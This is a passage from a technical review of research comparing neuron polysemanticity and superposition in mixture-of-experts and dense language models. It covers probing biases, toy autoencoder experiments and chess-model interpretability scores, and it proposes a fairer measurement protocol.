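We can estimate how much picking the maximum adds to the score by assuming that every expert and every dense layer has a true score of 0.8, that their errors are independent, and that the score behaves like a share of correct answers. The standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2/n) for n test tokens, which is 0.032 for an expert and 0.011 for a dense layer. By a standard formula that appears in the mathematics paper *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), the highest of 1,024 such scores is on average about 3.3 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of 32 is about 2.1 above. The table shows the results.

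| | 156 test tokens | 1,250 test tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 candidates | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 candidates | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The MoE would score about 0.90 and the dense model about 0.82, even though neither is better. Most of this false gap of 0.08 comes from the small test sets. If experts also had 1,250 test tokens, the gap would fall to just over 0.01. Giving the dense model 1,024 candidates instead would reduce it only to 0.07.

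The assumptions probably exaggerate the effect in some ways. Independent errors are close to the worst case, and real errors are related because all the layers of a dense model are tested on the same tokens and neighboring layers compute similar things. True scores also differ, so if only five experts handle LaTeX, chance can only affect which of those five ranks first. Herbst and colleagues count the experts in each layer that score within 95% of the best one for a concept, which gives a rough estimate of how many could rank first by chance.

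In other ways the calculation understates the bias. F1 is about 10% noisier than accuracy, and tokens from the same document carry less information than independent ones. Routers also spread tokens unevenly. An expert that receives only 50 of the 5,000 tokens has about 12 for testing, and if it is right 80% of the time, it gets all 12 right in 7% of cases. A hundred such experts would produce about seven perfect scores by luck. The 0.10 therefore illustrates how large the bias could be, and nobody should subtract it from a published score.

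Picking the maximum also distorts the comparison between k = 1 and k = 64, because scores close to 1 have less room to rise. Suppose the true scores are 0.80 with one neuron and 0.95 with 64, in both architectures. Under the same assumptions, the true gap of 0.15 would be measured as about 0.09 in the MoE and 0.14 in the dense model. The concept would wrongly seem more concentrated in single neurons in the MoE.

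These concerns would not apply if Herbst and colleagues chose the best expert on one set of tokens and scored it on another. They describe a training set and a test set, but no separate set for choosing the layer and expert, and they state no minimum number of tokens per expert.

### Tokens that the router has already sorted

Even with unlimited test tokens, scoring an expert only on the tokens it receives would make its neurons look less polysemantic than identical neurons in a dense layer. For example, a neuron in a dense layer might activate on 90% of tokens inside LaTeX fractions and on all German verbs. The test set has 1,000 fraction tokens and 1,000 others, 200 of which are German verbs. A neuron with the same weights might sit in an expert that receives half of the fraction tokens and 300 of the others, but no German.

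| Neuron and test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense neuron, all 2,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Expert neuron, the 800 routed tokens | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Expert neuron, all 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Dense neuron, the same 800 tokens | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The score on routed tokens is conditional on the expert running. The unconditional score uses all tokens and counts the neuron's activation as zero when its expert is off. This corrects the recall, since the neuron misses every fraction that goes to another expert. But precision stays at 1.00, because the router still doesn't send the German verbs to this expert. Only testing the dense neuron on the same 800 tokens shows that the two neurons are equally good.

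A monosemantic neuron can still have a low unconditional score. Suppose a model has eight perfect fraction neurons, one in each of eight experts, and each expert receives an eighth of the fraction tokens. Each neuron has perfect precision but a recall of only 1/8, which gives it an unconditional F1 of 0.22. Precision and recall therefore need to be reported separately. An unconditional probe with a larger k, free to choose neurons from any expert, would show whether the layer as a whole represents the concept well.

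The filter can also unbalance the test set. Suppose an expert receives 20% of the 2,500 tokens with the concept and 5% of the 2,500 without it, or 500 and 125. A probe that has learned nothing and always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.89 on these tokens. On the original balanced sample, the same probe would get 0.67. In general, if a share p of the tokens has the concept, always answering "yes" gives

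F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

Lasy and colleagues raise the same issue about scores for written descriptions of whole experts, where the constant answer gets 0.67 when half the examples are positive and 0.26 when 15% are. In probing, picking the best expert adds to this bias, because the experts with the most unbalanced tokens start with the highest scores. Both k = 1 and k = 64 would then score well without any clean neuron. Herbst and colleagues balanced the original sample but mention no rebalancing after the filter. Rebalancing each expert's tokens would be easy, as would reporting a measure that gives constant answers no credit. Gurnee and colleagues computed such a measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, and got much the same results as with F1, but their dense models had no filter to upset the balance.

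The filter doesn't always help the expert. If the router sends all mathematics to one expert, a probe for denominators has to distinguish them from numerators and exponents, without easy negatives from ordinary prose. The effect probably also varies between concepts. Ye and colleagues point out that the router can read only part of the token's vector. In the six MoEs they studied, the part the router can't read carried most of the information about language, token identity and position, especially in the middle layers. Filtering in those layers may help more with concepts about a token's function than with concepts such as capital letters.

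Herbst and colleagues deliberately use the filter to measure what neurons represent inside the expert. A good argument for this is that running every expert on every token would count responses that never affect the model's output in normal use. Someone examining an MoE can also see which experts ran, and may reasonably use that information when interpreting a neuron.

This justifies the conditional score as a description of an expert in use, but it doesn't justify comparing that score with an unfiltered dense one, because the MoE score also reflects the router's filtering of tokens. Including that filtering is fair when measuring how easy the finished model is to interpret. Testing whether routing leads training to produce neurons that respond to fewer things requires scoring both kinds of neuron on the same tokens.

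### More chances to find a clean neuron

A best-neuron score also favors whichever model has more neurons. Suppose that in OLMoE, OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, one neuron in 500,000 is a clean detector for any given concept, and that these detectors are scattered at random. OLMoE, with 1,048,576 neurons, would have at least one for 88% of concepts. OLMo-7B, with 352,256, would have one for 51%, and OLMo-1B, with 131,072, for 23%. The typical neuron would be equally polysemantic in all three models, but the score would make OLMoE look much less polysemantic.

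Choosing and scoring the neuron on separate tokens leaves this advantage in place, because the extra clean neurons are real and are part of the capacity effect. Using a dense baseline with as many neurons per layer as the MoE removes the advantage, as does reporting the share of neurons that are clean.

The way the probe chooses neurons gives the MoE another advantage, which would remain even if the layers had equal width. At k = 1, the method selects the neuron with the largest mean difference in each dense layer and computes a test score only for that neuron. In an MoE, it does this for every expert. The best score is therefore chosen from 1,024 neurons in OLMoE and from 32 in OLMo-7B.

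This matters because the mean difference is a poor guide to how well a neuron separates two groups. One neuron might average 10 on concept tokens and 8 on the rest, with so much variation that the groups overlap heavily. Another might always be at 1 on concept tokens and at 0 otherwise. The second is a perfect detector, but the first is selected because its mean difference is larger. The perfect detector is therefore never scored if both neurons are in the same dense layer, but it is scored if they are in different experts, which makes the MoE look better even though the neurons are the same. Antverg and Belinkov warn more generally that common methods don't separate the quality of a probe from the quality of the ranking used to choose its neurons.

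At k = 1, a simple alternative is to fit a one-neuron probe to every neuron and rank them by how well they predict the training labels. For slightly larger k, Gurnee and colleagues narrowed the candidates by mean difference and then used an algorithm that finds the provably best set of neurons, though this algorithm takes much more computation.

### A fairer protocol

A test could equalize candidates, tokens and neurons at once by using the wide dense baseline for OLMoE, which has 65,536 neurons in each of its 16 layers.

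1. Collect 40,000 balanced tokens per concept, so that an average expert receives 5,000. Leave out experts that receive fewer than, say, 200 tokens with the concept or 200 without it, and report how many that excludes.
2. Divide every dense layer at random into 64 groups of 1,024 neurons and pair each group with an expert in the same layer of the MoE. Both models then have 1,024 candidates of equal size. When an expert drops out, its paired group does too.
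3. Fit the probes on half of each expert's tokens, choose the best expert or group on a quarter, and report its score on the remaining quarter. Keep tokens from one document in the same part.
4. Score each dense group on the tokens of its paired expert, rebalanced in the same way for both. Then score both models on all the tokens, counting an expert neuron as zero when its expert is off.

The larger sample takes little extra compute, since the models only have to process the text and need no further training. If the two models split text into tokens differently, researchers can match the tokens by their position in the original text.

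With the dense scores from step 4, researchers can divide the usual gap between filtered expert neurons and unfiltered dense ones. Let F mean the F1 score:

F(expert, routed tokens) − F(dense, all tokens) = [F(expert, routed tokens) − F(dense, routed tokens)] + [F(dense, routed tokens) − F(dense, all tokens)]

The first bracket is the difference between the neurons when both process the same tokens. The second is what the filter adds to the score of an unchanged dense neuron. In the fraction example, the second bracket accounts for the whole gap of 0.09.

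Two controls would help catch any remaining bias. One is to shuffle the concept labels among each expert's tokens and rerun the whole procedure. The shuffled labels contain no information for a neuron to detect, so any difference between the architectures comes from the measurement. The shuffle has to stay within each expert's tokens to preserve the balance of positive and negative examples.

The other control replaces neurons with random mixtures of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied a layer's activations by random matrices and found that single neurons predicted compound words better than single random mixtures did. To compare architectures, a researcher could mix the neurons within each expert and within each dense group of 1,024. If the MoE leads by 0.10 with the original neurons and by 0.08 with the mixtures, only about 0.02 of its lead depends on how well features line up with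 neurons.

A comparison should report averages as well as these maxima, because the best neuron shows whether a model has a clean detector for a concept, but polysemanticity is a property of all its neurons. But averaging F1 over every neuron and a fixed list of concepts would be misleading, because 58 concepts can't cover what a million neurons respond to. For example, a neuron that responds only to chess openings would score badly on all 58.

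A better test begins with the neuron. Researchers can sample neurons at random, as Korznikov and colleagues did, and collect inputs for each one at all levels of activation and from every kind of text it processes. They can measure what share of the neuron's activations its best single description explains. This test could detect a neuron that responds to both preprocessor directives and spices, which a probe for either topic alone could miss.

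Tests that start from the neuron need a rule for words with several meanings. A neuron that activates on "bank" in both finance and geography may look polysemantic when it only detects the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examined 407 such words in nine dense models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Sentences that used the same word in different senses activated more similar sets of neurons than sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words. In GPT-2, a conservative correction for word form removed the polysemantic flag from 6.5% of flagged neurons in one layer and 10.4% on average across layers.

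The size of this error could differ between architectures. Ye and colleagues traced 500 colons through one MoE and found that they took visibly different paths through the experts depending on whether they marked a Python type, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. A dense neuron that detects colons would respond to all three uses, while an expert neuron with the same weights might receive only one of them and so look more specific. Running the count twice, first with all uses of a word or symbol as one feature and then with each use as a separate feature, would show how much of an MoE's advantage depends on this choice.

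## Judging the toy-model comparisons

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so any measure of its polysemanticity depends on guesses about them. Toy models avoid this problem because researchers create the features themselves. Chaudhari and colleagues compared toy MoEs with dense models, and in their main test they gave both the same total number of hidden dimensions. By their measure, the MoEs had less superposition. This is evidence that routing changes how a small model uses its dimensions, but the MoEs also reconstructed their inputs less well and probably stored fewer features. In a second set of tests, they matched the models on active dimensions instead. Each added expert then increased the MoE's capacity, so those results can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of capacity.

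### The task and the score

The task is the one from the pentagon example, reconstructing n feature values from fewer hidden dimensions. In the MoE, each expert e is a complete small autoencoder with m hidden dimensions:

h_e = W_e x

x′_e = ReLU(W_eᵀ h_e + b_e)

A linear router picks k experts for each input, and the output is the gate-weighted sum of their reconstructions. Each feature is present or absent independently of the others.

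Chaudhari and colleagues measure superposition by the number of features per dimension. For a dense model, this is ‖W‖²/m, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and m is the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues used the inverse of this ratio. They reasoned that the vector for a represented feature has a length of about 1 and the vector for an ignored feature has a length of about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. If ‖W‖²/m is above 1, the model represents more features than it has dimensions.

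The pentagon model has five features in two dimensions and should score 2.5. But if its feature directions lengthen enough to make up for the bias, each has a squared length of 1.45 and the score rises to 3.6. A high score can therefore come partly from longer directions.

For an MoE, the formula is

features per dimension = (1/k) Σ_e p_e ‖W_e‖²/m

where p_e is a measure of how much the model uses expert e. Rotating the feature directions changes neither version of the score, so both measure superposition and can't show whether single neurons are polysemantic.

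### Equal dimensions but unequal parameters

The main test uses 100 equally important features and compares a dense model that has 20 hidden dimensions with the three MoEs described earlier, which divide 20 dimensions among four, ten or 20 experts. The dense model had the highest score, and the MoEs' scores fell as the number of experts rose. The dense model also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap was smaller for MoEs with more experts.

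Chaudhari and colleagues describe these models as having equal total parameters, but that is true only of the matrices W. Each expert also has its own bias for all 100 features, and the router has 100 weights per expert.

| | Dense | 4 experts | 10 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions per expert | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Active experts | all | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Active dimensions | 20 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
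| Weights in W | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Biases | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Router weights | 0 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total parameters | 2,100 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Parameters used per input | 2,100 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 3,000 |

The MoE with 20 experts stores almost three times as many parameters as the dense model and also uses more on each input. A dense model with the MoE's total of 6,000 parameters would have 59 hidden dimensions. With feature directions of length 1, it could score at most 100/59, or about 1.7, while the 20-dimension dense model can score up to 5. Matching total parameters could therefore lower the dense model's score considerably without any routing.

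In these toy models, router weights and biases can partly replace hidden dimensions, although they are too few to matter in a large language model and it is debatable whether they should count as room for features. Suppose an expert runs only when feature 7 is present, and its bias for that feature is 0.5 and its weights for it are zero. Its output for feature 7 is then always 0.5. If the feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for an output of zero. The router and the bias would remove three quarters of the error, but feature 7 would still be scored as not represented.

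Moving from dense to MoE also cuts the number of active dimensions from 20 to four or five. When each feature is present in a tenth of inputs, an input has ten features on average. The dense model can use 20 dimensions to represent them, while an MoE can use at most five.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that models with sparser routing have less superposition. This test gives little support for that, because the share of active experts varies only slightly across the three MoEs (25%, 20% and 25%). The MoEs with four and 20 experts have the same routing sparsity but different scores, so something else must explain the difference. It could be the size of the experts, how many are active at once, or how the formula handles that number.

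### Dividing by the number of active experts

The paper gives the usage term p_e two meanings. The formula gives a proper average over experts if p_e is the probability that expert e runs, but if p_e is the expert's average gate, dividing by k makes the score k times too small.

Suppose every expert stored two features per dimension, like the dense model. With average gates, the MoE with four experts would still score 2, because only one of its experts runs. The MoE with ten experts would score 1 and the one with 20 would score 0.4, so both would appear free of superposition. The paper's code is public, so anyone could check which version produced the published scores.

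The gates can also distort the score in the opposite direction. If five experts run with gates of 0.2 and only one of them stores a feature, that expert has to output five times the feature's value for the total to be right. Its direction for the feature then needs a squared length of about 5, so it counts as five features in the score. Dividing average gates by k would roughly cancel this error, but only for features that a single active expert stores. When all five active experts store the feature, none has to scale up its output, and the score comes out too low.

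The four-expert MoE avoids both problems because it runs one expert at a time with a gate of 1. Its lower score compared with the dense model is therefore the most reliable result of the test. The formula could account for some or all of the further drops at 10 and 20 experts.

### Cleaner coding or fewer features

A model can have less superposition because it arranges the same features better or because it stores fewer of them. Chaudhari and colleagues favor the first explanation, writing that their MoEs represent the same number of features as the dense model, but more monosemantically and with a negligible difference in loss.

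The score points to the second explanation. The dense model and the MoE with four experts both have 20 dimensions, so multiplying either score by 20 gives a rough count of the stored features, provided the MoE uses its experts about equally. If the dense model scored 2 and the MoE 1.5, they would store about 40 and 30 features. The MoE's count also includes copies, since several experts can store the same feature, so the number of different features could be even lower. The test had no loss term to balance the experts, so uneven use could change this result.

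The higher loss is also consistent with fewer stored features. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analyzed a dense autoencoder much like this one. They proved that without superposition, a model with m hidden dimensions can reduce its loss by at most an amount proportional to pm, where p is the probability that a feature is present. This is because such a model can represent only m features, and representing each one reduces the loss by an amount proportional to p.

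Superposition can achieve far more when features are very rare. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced ReLU with a function that raises each output to an odd power q, and the reduction then grows with pm^q. For 20 dimensions and a power of 3, that is 400 times as much, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires more than 8,000 features for this, so the figure doesn't apply to a ReLU model with 100. But in that model too, giving up superposition without adding dimensions means representing fewer features.

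Whether the gap in loss is negligible depends on how rare the features are. A model that ignores a feature does best by always guessing its average value, which gives an expected squared error of

p/3 − p²/4

This is 0.031 when p is 0.1 and 0.0033 when p is 0.01. If the reported loss is a sum over features, as in Elhage and colleagues' model, a gap of 0.03 to 0.08 is equivalent to ignoring between one and three more features in the first case, and between nine and 24 in the second. (The paper plots loss on a logarithmic scale. If the gap is instead a difference between natural logarithms, the MoEs' loss is 3% to 8% higher.)

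Counting the features that each model can reconstruct would settle the matter. Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of this kind of count. For each feature i, they compute

R²_i = 1 − (mean squared error on feature i)/(variance of feature i)

R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. A researcher could count the features that the whole model reconstructs with an R² above, say, 0.9. If the MoE reconstructs as many features as the dense model and its feature directions overlap less, it encodes them more cleanly. If it reconstructs fewer, the lower overlap may only mean that it stores fewer features. This count also works for any number of active experts, because it depends on the final output and not on the lengths of the feature directions.

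### Adding experts at equal active size

Chaudhari and colleagues also ran tests with two or three features. In these tests, one expert ran at a time and had as many dimensions as the dense model. They varied the sparsity of the features and the importance of the last one, trained ten models for each combination, and kept the one with the lowest loss. The dense models switched abruptly between ignoring the last feature, storing it in superposition, and giving it its own dimension. As the number of experts grew, these changes became more gradual and superposition generally fell.

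Every added expert brings its own dimensions, however.

| Features | Dimensions per expert | Total, dense | Total, 2 experts | Total, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | not run |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

All the dense models have fewer dimensions than features. All but one of the MoEs have at least as many dimensions as features, so they could in principle store every feature without superposition. The exception has three features and two one-dimensional experts, and Chaudhari and colleagues report that its experts superimpose features. With two features, the MoE keeps the last feature, which the dense model drops, and they attribute this to the MoE having "the capacity".

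With two equally important features, a dense model with one dimension can again use the directions 1 and −1, so it makes errors only when both features are present. This happens with probability p², and the expected squared error is p²/3.

Two one-dimensional experts can avoid superposition. One stores feature 1, the other feature 2, and the router picks the expert whose feature is larger. When both features are present, the model reproduces the larger exactly and loses the smaller, which gives an expected error of p²/6.

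| | Dense, 1 dimension | Two experts | Dense, 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | yes | no | no |
| Expected squared error | p²/3 | p²/6 | 0 |

The MoE has half the error of the small dense model and no superposition. A dense model with two dimensions also has no superposition, and it makes no errors. Capacity therefore explains the whole reduction in superposition, and routing only adds the error from running one expert at a time.

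The same problem affects the conclusion about routing sparsity, because none of these tests varies routing sparsity among MoEs with the same total number of dimensions. Going from one expert to two and then three makes routing sparser, but it also doubles and triples the total. The test with 100 features kept the total fixed, but its MoEs all had roughly the same routing sparsity.

### Does routing reduce interference?

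Chaudhari and colleagues give two reasons to expect less superposition in an MoE. The first is the argument from 2022 that dedicated neurons take little compute when only some experts run. The second is the interference argument that a feature in an MoE competes for space only with features in the same expert, so there should be less pressure to use superposition.

An expert also has fewer dimensions, though. A standard mathematical result, the Welch bound, shows why this matters. Define a feature's interference as the sum of its squared overlaps with all the other features. If F feature directions of length 1 share m dimensions, their average interference is at least

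F/m − 1

The pentagon reaches this minimum, 5/2 − 1 = 1.5. For 40 features in a dense model with 20 dimensions, the minimum is 40/20 − 1 = 1. If four experts with five dimensions each store ten features apiece, the minimum is 10/5 − 1, which is also 1. Dividing the features among experts reduces both the number of features that share a space and the dimensions of that space by a factor of four.

In a smaller comparison at equal size, with 20 features of decreasing importance, Chaudhari and colleagues did find far less interference in an MoE with three experts of two dimensions each than in a dense model with six dimensions. The two models represented about the same number of features, with similar lengths. By the Welch bound, both models have the same minimum interference if they store equally many features, counting copies. The dense model could still be above its minimum, for instance if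 it gives important features their own dimensions and crowds the rest together. The MoE would then have spread its features more evenly, which is an effect of routing but a different one from needing less superposition.

Less interference might even lead to more superposition. In the toy model, interference limits superposition, so superposition increases when features are rarer and interfere less often. Lasy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole experts. They argue that a router benefits from sending unrelated subjects to the same expert, because their features rarely occur together and can share neurons with little interference.

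Independent features are also hard to divide among experts. If the router can run only one expert and the features in an input belong to four different experts, the model loses most of those features. It can avoid this by storing copies of features in several experts, but the copies take up space.

Another experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues shows how serious this can be. They trained MoEs with ten experts of ten dimensions each on 100 features, again with one expert active. Experts that cleanly represented exactly one feature ran on only 18% of the inputs containing that feature, so the model used a different expert on most of them. These experts ran on 67% of the inputs where their feature was the only one present.

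These MoEs have 100 dimensions in total, one for each feature, and a dense model with 100 dimensions could represent all 100 features without interference. Based on the counts given earlier, each MoE cleanly represents about seven features with an ordinary random start, and about ten when the router starts out assigning features to experts. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't train a dense model of this size, and some of the MoEs' other features may be missing rather than in superposition. Still, the result suggests that at equal total dimensions, routing can make it harder to represent features cleanly when they occur independently.

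### A monosemantic MoE with 75 million experts

Chaudhari and colleagues also prove that an MoE can match a dense model without any superposition. Their construction assumes that no input has more features than one expert has dimensions. It gives every combination of that many features its own expert, and the router picks an expert that covers all the features present. A linear router can do this by adding up the input's values for each expert's features, because no expert can have a higher total than one that covers all the features present.

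With n features and m dimensions per expert, the construction needs one expert for each way to choose m features out of n. For 100 features and five dimensions, that is 75,287,520 experts with about 376 million dimensions between them. A dense model needs only 100 dimensions to represent the same features without superposition, however many are present at once. The construction shows that a router can select clean experts if there are enough of them, but it gives no reason to expect clean experts at equal capacity.

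### Data that experts can divide

Routing is more likely to help when the data fall into groups that different experts can handle. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, studied this case by comparing MoE and dense models with equal total parameters. In their linear model, the input values form blocks, and each example uses only one block, but every value has random noise. They treat this noise as a stand-in for interference inside a network. A dense model could learn the structure perfectly and match an MoE if there were no noise, but with noise it adds up the noise from all the blocks, while an expert processes only its own block.

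Suppose there are four equally common blocks with one value each. The model has to recover the value, which has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The best weight for an expert is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, which gives an expected squared error of 0.20. The best weight for a dense model is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of 0.50. A larger weight would add too much noise from the other three blocks.

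This is a routing effect at equal capacity, but it concerns prediction error, and Sun and colleagues assume in this analysis that the router always picks the right expert. The effect also depends on the block structure, which the 100 independent features in the main toy test lack.

Mankash and colleagues trained models on toy data with such groups. One of 32 hidden causes generates each example, and the model predicts one set of noisy bits from another. In their standard MoE, the choice of experts provided 2.97 of a possible 3.47 nats of information about the cause, so the router had largely learned the groups. But the causes remained mixed in the layer's output. They separated more clearly in a variant whose experts each write to their own output coordinates.

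The three models had the same accuracy, but the dense model had 82,800 parameters, the standard MoE 345,500 and the variant 202,600, so comparing either MoE with the dense model can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of capacity. Comparing the two MoEs is more useful. The standard MoE had 70% more parameters than the variant and its router tracked the causes about as well, but it still didn't keep the causes separate in its output. The experiment did not measure the neurons inside the experts, where routing is more likely to help.

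A small extension of the test with 100 features would show whether groups make the difference. The features could form four groups of 25, with each input drawing on only one group. The test would compare two dense autoencoders, with five and 20 dimensions, to an MoE with four five-dimensional experts, one of which is active per input. The MoE has router weights and more biases than the larger dense model, so a third dense model with 27 dimensions would match its 2,800 parameters.

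If routing helps, the MoE should reconstruct more features than either of the larger dense models, or as many with less overlap. Repeating the test with independent features would show whether that advantage depends on the groups. Models this small take very little compute to train, so each could be trained with dozens of random seeds.

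## Judging the chess-model comparison

Chess models fall between toy models, whose features are all known, and language models, whose features nobody can list. Yang and colleagues trained dense models and MoEs on written records of chess games and scored how well single neurons match the pieces on the board. They also varied the width of their dense layers, so their paper contains most of a two-baseline comparison, though in separate parts. On one of their two measures, a dense layer with half as many neurons as the MoEs store scores highest. This would be strong evidence against a routing effect if the dense models in both experiments were trained and scored the same way, but that is uncertain.

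### A board to check neurons against

The models read games in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and predict the next character. The notation doesn't show the board, but the moves determine it, so a program can label every position with the pieces on it. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a chess model with eight layers and a residual width of 512. It predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes that read its whole residual stream recover the pieces' positions with an F1 of 0.98. The model therefore tracks the board, but these results don't show whether single neurons do.

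Karvonen and colleagues list 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "white knight on f3". They designed two scores for sparse autoencoder features, and Yang and colleagues applied both to feed-forward neurons in the sixth layer. Each score treats a neuron as "on" when its activation exceeds some fraction t of its maximum.

Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property:

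coverage = average over properties of the highest F1 that any neuron reaches at any t

Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 300 of 1,000 positions. A neuron is active in 250 positions, and the knight is on f3 in 240 of them, so the neuron's precision is 0.96, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.87. If no other neuron has a higher F1, this property contributes a score of 0.87 to the average.

Reconstruction scores neurons together. Researchers use one set of games to find every neuron that detects some property with a precision of at least 0.95. In a second set, they predict that a property holds whenever any neuron found for it is on, and compute the F1 of the whole predicted board.

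The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose four neurons fire only when the knight is present, each in a different quarter of the positions that have it. Each neuron has an F1 of only 0.40, but together they detect the knight every time. Karvonen and colleagues found many features that detect a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. These features help reconstruction more than coverage.

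Both scores penalize some polysemanticity. A neuron that activates for a knight on f3 and also for an unrelated queen on d5 will usually have low precision for both. The positions come from real games at their natural frequency, so a neuron's precision can't be inflated by a convenient choice of negative examples. But both scores depend on the best detectors and ignore the other neurons, and a wider layer has more chances to contain a good detector. Karvonen and colleagues saw something similar with autoencoders, where 8,192 features scored higher than 4,096 on the same chess model. A neuron that responds only to something outside the 768 properties, such as forks, also adds little to either score.

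Pieces that haven't moved can also inflate reconstruction scores, because early in a game the number of characters so far is enough to guess most of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore leave out pieces on their starting squares. When they included them, features from the model's first layer, which has very little information about the board, scored 0.52 instead of 0.01. Yang and colleagues describe the properties as covering the full board and don't mention this exclusion. If they didn't apply it, part of every score reflects only how far the game has progressed.

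### Wider and sparser dense layers

Yang and colleagues began with dense models. They kept the residual width at 512 and gave each layer 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 neurons (2 to 16 times the residual width). Coverage rose with the number of neurons, reaching 0.53 at 8,192.

They also enlarged the residual stream from 64 to 512 while keeping four neurons per residual dimension. That raised coverage too, but they conclude that adding neurons alone is a better use of parameters. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the two sets of models differ in size. Excluding embeddings, the models with larger residual streams have roughly 0.4 to 25 million parameters, while those that only added neurons have 17 to 75 million.

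Making activations sparser, either by replacing GELU with ReLU or by keeping only the k largest activations, usually raised coverage. The gains were larger in bigger models, although the sparsest models were not always the best. None of these models has experts or a router, so in chess, extra neurons and sparse activation can each improve the score without routing.

### The active-matched comparison

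Yang and colleagues matched active parameters between their dense and MoE models. Each dense layer has 4,096 neurons, and each MoE layer runs two of its eight 2,048-neuron experts. The MoEs are Switch, a standard design, and MoE-X, their own, which has ReLU experts and a router that favors experts with few active neurons.

| | Neurons stored | Neurons used per token | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
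|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Switch | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are so close that differences in how well the models know chess are unlikely to explain the scores. Yang and colleagues also score each expert neuron's activation multiplied by its gate, so a neuron counts as off whenever its expert is off. This avoids the error of testing expert neurons only on the tokens routed to them, but the router can still raise a neuron's precision by not sending it other positions.

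Both MoEs beat the dense models on both scores. They also store four times as many neurons.

### Adding the wide dense layer

The total-matched baseline would be a dense layer of 16,384 neurons with the same residual width. The width study stops at 8,192 neurons, but that is enough to try the decomposition. The signs are reversed because higher scores are better here.

| Difference in coverage | Switch | MoE-X |
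|---|---|---|
| MoE minus dense with 4,096 neurons | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Dense with 8,192 minus dense with 4,096 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| MoE minus dense with 8,192 neurons | −0.106 | −0.102 |

Taken at face value, the results show that doubling the dense layer to 8,192 neurons improves coverage more than twice as much as switching to either MoE, even though the MoEs have twice as many neurons from which to pick the best. Unless a further doubling would lower coverage, routing would then reduce coverage by at least 0.10 relative to a dense model of equal size.

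This calculation takes 0.53 from the width study and 0.356 from the matched comparison, so it is valid only if the 4,096-neuron model scores about 0.356 in both. Yang and colleagues plot the width study's scores but give only the 8,192-neuron score in the text. Other details give reason to doubt that the 4,096-neuron scores match.

- ReLU usually improved coverage in the sparsity study, but in the matched comparison the dense ReLU model scores 0.044 below the GELU one.
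- In the width study, a sparse autoencoder trained on a dense model scored 0.45. That is above MoE-X's 0.428, yet Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X is more interpretable than the autoencoder. (They may be referring to reconstruction, or to an MoE-X with more active experts.)
- The main text gives the length of training as 60,000 steps and the appendix gives it as 600,000. Coverage keeps rising after the loss has leveled off, so two dense models with the same loss could have quite different coverage.

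If the runs aren't comparable, their absolute scores don't carry over, but the gain from doubling the layer may. Yang and colleagues write that larger dense models "eventually" outperform the autoencoder's 0.45, which suggests that the narrower ones did not. If the 4,096-neuron model in the width study scored 0.45 or less, doubling its width added at least 0.08, and adding 0.08 to 0.356 gives 0.436, slightly above both MoEs. If it scored 0.50, doubling added only 0.03, and a second gain of that size would still leave a 16,384-neuron layer at 0.416, just below both MoEs. So capacity probably explains most of the coverage gap and may explain all of it, but we can infer a large negative routing effect only if the runs are comparable.

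The width study reports only coverage, not reconstruction, where MoE-X has its biggest lead, 0.232 over the dense GELU model. But Yang and colleagues plot both scores for dense layers of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 neurons beside MoEs with one, two and four active experts. They compare models with equal active parameters and report that MoE-X scores higher each time, especially on reconstruction. Comparing the 8,192-neuron dense layer with the MoEs that use 4,096 neurons is more useful for separating capacity from routing.

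### ReLU experts

Switch and MoE-X store and use the same number of neurons, so neuron count can't explain the difference between them. Yang and colleagues tested the two changes separately.

| Experts | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Standard | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | Favors sparse experts | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | Standard | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | Favors sparse experts | 0.428 | 0.840 |

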